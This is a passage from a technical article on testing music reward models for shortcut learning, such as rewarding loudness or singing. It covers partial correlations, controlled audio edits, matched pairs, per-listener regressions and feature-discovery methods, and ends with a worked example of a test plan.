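At a correlation of 0.95, researchers need about ten times as many votes to reach the same precision. Correlations this high are realistic for music, since SongEval's five axes all correlate above 0.95 with one another. CMI-RM's scores for musicality and alignment correlate at 0.85, which causes a milder version of the same problem.

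The combined effect of loudness and brightness is much easier to measure than their separate effects. When the two features have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is 39 times the variance of the estimated sum. A study can therefore show clearly that loud, bright clips win while providing almost no evidence about which feature matters.

Pairwise votes don't test every feature of the music. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference measurable if the feature differs between the two items that people compare, and expressed if it also predicts which one they choose. On Music Arena, a pair usually contains two pieces with vocals or two instrumentals, so the votes provide little evidence about whether people prefer singing. A scorer trained on these votes may still give singing a large bonus or penalty,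 but that would come from something other than direct comparisons of music with and without singing.

How researchers generate the items determines what they can measure. Movva and colleagues compared two chatbot datasets whose annotators had the same instructions. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether the chatbot engaged with the question. In the other, researchers prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, and the answers differed mostly in content. MusicRL's pairs came from one generator and Music Arena's come from many, so the two sets of votes probably measure different things even if the voters have the same taste.

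### Correlation after controlling for quality

The weakest useful test needs no new audio. Researchers take clips with scores and human quality ratings, measure a suspect feature such as loudness, and calculate how closely the score follows loudness once quality is accounted for. This is the partial correlation. Suppose the correlations are 0.60 between score and quality, 0.50 between score and loudness, and 0.20 between quality and loudness. Then

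partial correlation = (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.20) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.20²)) = 0.38 / 0.784 ≈ 0.48.

We would expect only 0.12 of the original 0.50 from loud clips being better. Loudness accounts for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in score that quality does not explain.

Random error in quality ratings can produce a partial correlation that would disappear if quality were measured perfectly. For example, if the score's correlation with loudness is only 0.30 and quality's correlation with loudness is 0.35, the partial correlation is 0.12. If 30% of the variance in the quality ratings is noise, correcting for it reduces the partial correlation to exactly zero. Purely random error in the ratings could not fully account for the 0.48, because the error would have to be so large that the score's correlation with true quality exceeded 1.

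A harder problem is that the score may respond to something that often accompanies loudness, such as heavy compression or a particular genre. Also, if the people who rated quality heard the clips at different volumes and gave louder ones higher marks, controlling for quality removes part of the effect the test is looking for. So a large partial correlation is a good reason to run a better test, but a small one doesn't rule out that the score responds to loudness.

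### Changing one feature at a time

In a controlled edit, researchers change only one feature of a clip and score both versions. If they change the loudness, genre can't explain a difference in the scores, because both versions have the same genre.

Music researchers have used this idea for over a decade and named it after Clever Hans, a horse in Germany at the start of the 20th century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was watching for small changes in the questioner's posture, and he failed when blindfolded or when nobody present knew the answer. Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, ran two experiments on three music-recognition systems with excellent test results and concluded that none of them used musical knowledge. Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes a system that recognised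 seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. Each rhythm in the dataset tended to have its own tempo, and the system had learned to estimate tempo. Slightly changing the speed of the test recordings reduced its accuracy to chance.

*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) criticizes the field for routinely treating agreement with a dataset's labels as evidence that a system responds to the right things in the music. Pairwise accuracy can easily be misread in the same way. *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) notes that slight and irrelevant changes to the audio can suddenly make such systems useless, and these failures can reveal what a system relies on.

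The clearest example is a test that removes sound people can't hear. In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar examined genre classifiers that did very well on a standard set of recordings from ten genres. They filtered out everything below 20 hertz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing, and checked that they couldn't tell the filtered recordings from the originals. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 32%. A simple decision tree that used only the inaudible frequencies reached 60%, where guessing gives 10%. The tree's accuracy fell to 22% after the researchers removed faulty and duplicate recordings and made sure that no artist appeared in both the training and test sets. The inaudible frequencies had apparently helped to identify particular recordings or artists.

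An inaudible edit needs no listening test, because a preference that depends on it can't have come from what the raters heard. If the edit is audible, listeners also have to compare the original and edited copies, because their choices show how to interpret the change in score.

| | Listeners prefer the edited copy | Listeners don't care |
|---|---|---|
| **The score rises** | The model learned a rater criterion | The model learned a shortcut |
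| **The score stays the same** | The model misses something listeners notice | Neither responds to the feature |

The new listeners should hear the clips as the original raters did. If those raters heard clips at their natural volume, the test should preserve the difference in volume. Even if the finding falls in the top left cell, the score may be unacceptable, because designers who wanted to measure musicality would object to a preference for volume however many people share it.

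In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this double test on reward models, which judge chatbot answers. They made answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, with 100 questions for each change, and three people judged each pair. The reward models chose the list-like version about nine times in ten, but people mostly liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%. Without the human judgments, lists would have looked like the models' strongest bias.

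When only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54% of the time, a surprisingly weak preference. A model can turn a slight preference in the votes into a near-constant one, so how often the score rises is a poor measure of bias. For a Bradley–Terry scorer, the size of the rise is a better measure. If 60% of listeners choose the louder copy, its score should be about 0.41 higher. A gap of 2 would be far too large, even though the score and the listeners favour the same copy.

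Edits also have side effects. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifted the pitch of recordings to test whether a genre classifier depended on their exact tuning. Pitch-shifting software can smear drums or add a metallic ring, and either might lower a score. Bharadwaj and colleagues had the same problem with text, because a language model asked to add jargon may also tidy the grammar. They had the model rewrite the answer again to remove the jargon, and compared the two rewritten versions instead of using the original. A simple equivalent for pitch is to shift one copy up a semitone and back down, and another up half a semitone twice. Both copies go through the software twice, but only the second ends up higher.

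An average can also hide a response. If extra volume raises the scores of metal tracks and lowers those of piano pieces by the same amount, the mean change is zero. A quick plot of the change for each clip would reveal this.

### Matched pairs for what software can't edit

No filter can turn a jazz recording into an equally good pop recording, so the next best way to test a feature like genre is to compare clips that differ in that feature and are as alike as possible in everything else. Cyanite ran a test of this kind when it compared tracks with and without female lead vocals, balanced for genre and language. Matching works only for features that someone thought to match. If the tracks with female vocals also had newer production, any effect of the production on the score would look like an effect of the voice.

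Researchers who can train the model themselves can build training sets that differ only in the feature they want to test. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers to recognise five everyday sounds, including applause, birdsong and running liquid. In one pair, the first classifier learned applause from clips that also contained laughter and the second from clips without it, while the clips for the other sounds were identical. When the laughter was missing from the test clips, the first classifier's recall for applause, the share of applause clips it identified correctly, fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Recall for liquid fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the classifier had been trained on clips with a woman speaking and the speech was missing. Four of the five classifiers trained this way had learned the accompanying sound as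 a shortcut, and the exception was a dog classifier trained on clips with ticking clocks.

The same design could be used to test a disputed case, such as SongEval's scoring of jazz. Researchers could train one scorer on the existing ratings and another on a version in which well-rated and badly rated songs are equally common in every genre. If only the first scorer gave good jazz recordings low scores, the mix of songs in its training data would be the likely cause.

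Matching also makes tests harder, which can be useful. In *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues had general audio-language models compare 373 songs by 14 K-pop girl groups, but only with other songs by the same group, so a model couldn't rely on recognising a more famous act or a different style of production. They gave each model each pair in both orders, five times per order, to reduce the effects of position and chance. The rankings from the two most similar of the six model versions had an average correlation of 0.53, and the correlations for several other pairs of versions were close to zero or negative.

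The study also measured agreement among all six models at once with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across the groups. Six random rankings would average about 0.17, so one or two groups showed no sign of agreement beyond chance. The highest value corresponds to an average correlation of 0.31 between pairs of models. Models that ranked the music videos without sound agreed much more closely, with values from 0.47 to 0.77.

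The study had no human judgements of the songs, so it can't show which model, if any, agrees with human listeners. Songs by one group may be close in quality. The results do make labels from a single audio model look risky as training data, because a scorer trained on them learns to reproduce that model's judgements. The thinking version of Qwen3-Omni agreed weakly with all the other models, and the roughly 110,000 machine-made labels in CMI-Pref-Pseudo came from a model of that family.

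### One model per listener

All these tests treat listeners as a group. If half of them choose songs with singing and the other half avoid such songs, a test using an edit or a matched pair gives a result of 50%, the same as if nobody cared about singing. Distributional preference learning can detect that such votes are spread out, but it doesn't show which listeners prefer singing.

A regression with a separate weight for each listener does, provided the dataset records who cast each vote. Movva and colleagues fitted one to a dataset of chatbot comparisons:

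P(A beats B) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference),

where each annotator has a personal β. The model assumes that these weights follow a normal distribution and estimates its average and its standard deviation, τ. A τ near zero means that people agree about the feature. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points, with a τ of 0.42, almost twice that of the next. On average, annotators strongly disliked paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18% preferred them.

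Learning each person's taste in paragraphs from 16 of their conversations improved prediction only a little, raising the accuracy measure by about one percentage point. A small gain is to be expected from one feature among many, and music might have features on which people differ more.

Per-listener models mainly require many votes per person. MusicRL's users averaged one or two each, far too few to estimate each person's weights separately. Each of SongEval's 16 musicians rated about 600 songs, which would be enough, but 16 people can't represent the public. Per-listener models also describe only the disagreement that the trained scorer had to average over. Researchers still need edits or matched pairs to find out how the scorer handled that disagreement.

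### Finding features nobody thought to test

Editing a recording can confirm that a score responds to a feature you already suspect, such as loudness, but it won't reveal one you haven't thought to test, such as reverb. Researchers who study text reward models have developed several ways to search for features without listing candidates first, and each would need some adapting for audio.

#### Sparse autoencoders

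A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to something a person can name. They can then switch one pattern off and measure how much the score changes.

In a 7-billion-parameter preference model for chatbot answers, this revealed some very shallow patterns. The model penalised web addresses so heavily that an answer containing one could score below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" around a correct answer raised its score. Switching off the patterns responsible narrowed these gaps but often didn't close them, so other parts of the model must have contributed. The model was also fairly weak and trained on inconsistent data, and a better one might have subtler patterns.

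For a music scorer, the autoencoder could learn from the frozen encoder's embeddings. This takes a lot of audio, but enough is available because the audio doesn't need ratings. Naming the patterns is harder, because a person can skim twenty text snippets in a minute, but listening to twenty music clips takes several minutes, and the clips may have a dozen features in common.

Movva and colleagues applied autoencoders to the votes instead of the model. They subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and learned 32 patterns of difference, of which about four were active in any pair. One language model described each pattern, and another checked the description on new pairs. A regression that controlled for length then estimated each pattern's effect on the vote. On average, the patterns captured 67% of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved.

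The main finding was how much seven popular datasets disagree. Reddit users favour jokes and informal language, while annotators in two other datasets dislike them. On the chatbot comparison site LMArena, an answer that refused the request was 31 points less likely to win. Reward-model developers often pool such datasets, as Kim and colleagues did with four for TuneJury. The same analysis of TuneJury's sources might show whether, say, ratings from musicians and website visitors push the score in opposite directions on vocals. This would require reliable written descriptions of how clips differ, but audio-language models still make odd mistakes. The models that Bolaños and colleagues used described applause as an explosion.

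Movva and colleagues warn that their features may not cause people's choices. An unwanted feature can still do damage, because a reward model will learn any pattern that predicts the votes, whether or not it causes them.

#### Searching for the extremes

The inputs a scorer rates highest and lowest can show what it responds to. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten text reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", up to 256,000 answers per model. Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One scored "love" highest and the other "freedom". The first gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Some models also scored words for minority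 groups near the bottom, probably because such words often appear in answers that annotators rejected as harmful.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, perhaps only because common words are more positive. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in only two of the ten models for questions about the "best" thing, but in eight for questions about the "worst". The evidence for a general bias towards the familiar is therefore mixed. Such a bias would matter for music because a scorer that inherits a bias towards common sounds from its encoder would give unusual ones lower scores, regardless of what the raters thought.

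Nobody can score every possible clip, and a fragment of audio as short as a token is just a click. But it is easy to choose a few musical features and score every combination of their settings. The standard MIDI set, for example, has 128 instruments. Rendering one melody with each instrument, in 12 keys and at 10 tempos, gives 15,360 clips, which a scorer could process in an afternoon. The results would show how instrument, key and tempo affect the score for that melody across all of these combinations.

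For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used gradients to find word changes that would raise the score. Kim and colleagues tried the audio equivalent on TangoFlux by adjusting the starting noise. Sturm describes a cruder search, in which a program composed music at random and kept the pieces that a genre classifier rated as perfect examples. The classifier was 82% accurate on ten genres, but listeners could not recognise any of the genres in the pieces it selected.

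#### Masking parts of a clip

Bolaños and colleagues built a search method for audio that needs no access to the model's internals. A program silences random 100-millisecond pieces of a clip and records how the classifier's output changes to find the moments that matter most. It keeps the most important tenth and mutes the rest. Six audio-language models describe what is left, and a text model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of the same class. A description counts only if at least three of the six models produce it.

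The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for running liquid. For birdsong with wind, it gave "continuous sound", which is a fair clue for someone willing to listen to the audio. It correctly found no clock shortcut in the dog classifier.

Reward models don't have classes, so researchers would compare clips with very high and very low scores. The bigger limitation is that masking finds only brief events. It would probably detect a cough, a crowd noise or a vocal entry. But a muffled mix or a slow tempo runs through the whole clip, so no single tenth of a second would stand out.

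### Training a scorer to ignore surface changes

Once researchers know that an edit shouldn't matter, they can use it during training. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39% to 33%, and their performance on a standard benchmark held up. But always marking the edited version as the loser could teach a music scorer to penalize loudness when loudness should have no effect on the score.

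*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids that by leaving the labels unchanged. Before training, it makes copies of each winning answer with plainer formatting, tone or wording. During training, it measures how much the winning answer's lead over the losing one changes when a copy replaces the winner. If the lead changes a lot, or the losing answer scores higher than the copy, the model must be relying on surface features. The method then gives that pair less weight, down to a minimum of 10%. On the hardest part of a test designed to detect this reliance, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one.

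When the researchers calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained model hasn't learned any shortcuts yet, so its responses to the edits are a poor predictor of which pairs will cause trouble.

Liu and colleagues tested only text, but audio should be easier in one respect. Changing the volume by 3 decibels is exact and takes little effort, whereas rewording a sentence always risks changing its meaning. The method would help little with singing or genre, because neither can be edited so precisely.

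The method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) includes a penalty that needs no edits. The penalty equals the squared correlation between the score and each named feature, so training pushes those correlations towards zero. For music, this could be too strict. In the earlier example, quality and loudness had a correlation of 0.20, so even a perfect measure of quality would receive a small penalty for its correlation with loudness. A penalty on the partial correlation, controlling for quality, would be closer to what the designers want, but it requires separate quality ratings.

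### Collecting votes that can answer the question

Much of this analysis is necessary because of how people collected the votes. The simplest improvement is to prevent the correlations during collection. If a listening site sets the volume of each clip at random and records the setting, loudness has no systematic relation to genre, generator or quality. Researchers can then estimate from the votes how much volume matters to listeners, without the tenfold loss of precision. The same method works for excerpt length or which clip appears first.

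Separate questions help too, as CMI-Pref and MusicPrefs have shown, and would help more if different people answered them, which would limit halo effects.

Asking raters for their reasons is easy, but people are not very good at explaining their own choices. Movva and colleagues compared the patterns they had found in 5,000 pairs with annotators' written explanations. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active patterns, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. So reasons contain information, mixed with much that is vague or made up afterwards. They are most useful for suggesting what to test. If many Music Arena voters wrote that a track sounded "thin", someone could edit the bass and see whether the score changes.

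Researchers can also change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed volunteers short drives through a simple grid world with coins to collect and a goal to reach. Someone comparing two drives could favour the one that earned more points or the one with better decisions, and a learning algorithm has to assume which rule people use. Showing people the relevant numbers, or teaching them the intended rule beforehand, brought their choices much closer to that rule. Rewording the question had a smaller and less consistent effect. When volunteers applied their training to a new task, the benefit disappeared for one of the rules, perhaps because they were tired.

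Musicality has no correct numbers to show raters. Raters can still be trained and given carefully worded instructions, and Meta did both for Audiobox Aesthetics. This brings the criterion raters use closer to the intended axis. But listeners who have learned to ignore volume and judge only the composition give cleaner data about composition and less information about what they would play at home.

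### A test plan for one scorer

This example uses a hypothetical scorer trained on 10,000 public votes between clips from eight generators. It matches 70% of held-out votes. Its designers want it to measure musicality but suspect that it rewards loudness and singing. The results below are invented to show what each would mean.

To check what the votes could measure, the designers count how often the two clips in a pair differ in volume or in whether they have singing. Volume differs by more than 3 decibels in half the pairs, so the votes contain some information about it. But the generators that win most are also the loudest, which makes the effect of volume hard to separate from the effect of the generator. Only 4% of pairs compare a song with an instrumental, so the votes contain almost no information about singing.

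One test is to check whether the score still correlates with loudness after controlling for human ratings. Suppose ten people rate 200 new clips for musicality, at matched volume. If the correlations are the same as in the earlier example, the partial correlation between score and loudness is 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.58. This means that loudness, or something correlated with it, is affecting the score.

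To test **volume**, the designers make a copy of each of the 200 clips that is 6 decibels louder. The copies score 0.40 higher on average, so the scorer predicts that listeners will choose them 60% of the time. The designers play the pairs to new listeners on the original voting site, without matching the volume, and collect 800 choices. Listeners pick the louder copy 52% of the time, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. The scorer has learned to use loudness as a shortcut, probably because the successful generators were loud. If listeners had picked the louder copy 60% of the time, the scorer's prediction would have been correct, and the designers would have had to change the listening test.

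To test whether a score responds to singing, the designers assemble 300 pairs of one song and one instrumental. The two tracks in each pair come from the same generator and have the same genre, a similar tempo and similar musicality ratings. The designers use separate tracks instead of removing the vocals from songs because vocal-removal software leaves traces. The scores predict that people will choose the song 63% of the time. Twenty listeners judge 60 pairs each and choose it 52% of the time.

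Each listener's choices show whether the 52% comes from indifference or from a split in taste. If all twenty were indifferent, almost everyone would choose the song in 22 to 38 of their 60 pairs. Instead, half choose it about 45 times and the other half about 17 times, so their tastes are split. The scorer's 63% describes neither group, and more data won't fix that. The designers have to decide whether to remove the bonus for singing or offer two scores.

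To find features they didn't expect the score to respond to, the designers have the scorer rank 20,000 unrated clips. They take the top and bottom 1% from each generator, so that the top clips don't all come from the best generators. Listeners who don't know the scores then describe the clips. They call 40% of the top clips and 10% of the bottom ones "echoey", so the designers give reverb the same editing test as volume.

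With 15-second clips, the ratings and the two listening tests take about 25 hours of listening in total, much less than collecting 10,000 votes.

The designers retrain the scorer with random changes in volume. The louder copies now score only 0.03 higher, but accuracy on the old held-out votes falls from 70% to 68%. This drop doesn't justify going back to the old version, because the better generators were also louder in the old votes, which gave a scorer that responded to volume an unfair advantage. The designers then compare the two versions on 1,000 new votes, collected with the volume of every clip set at random.
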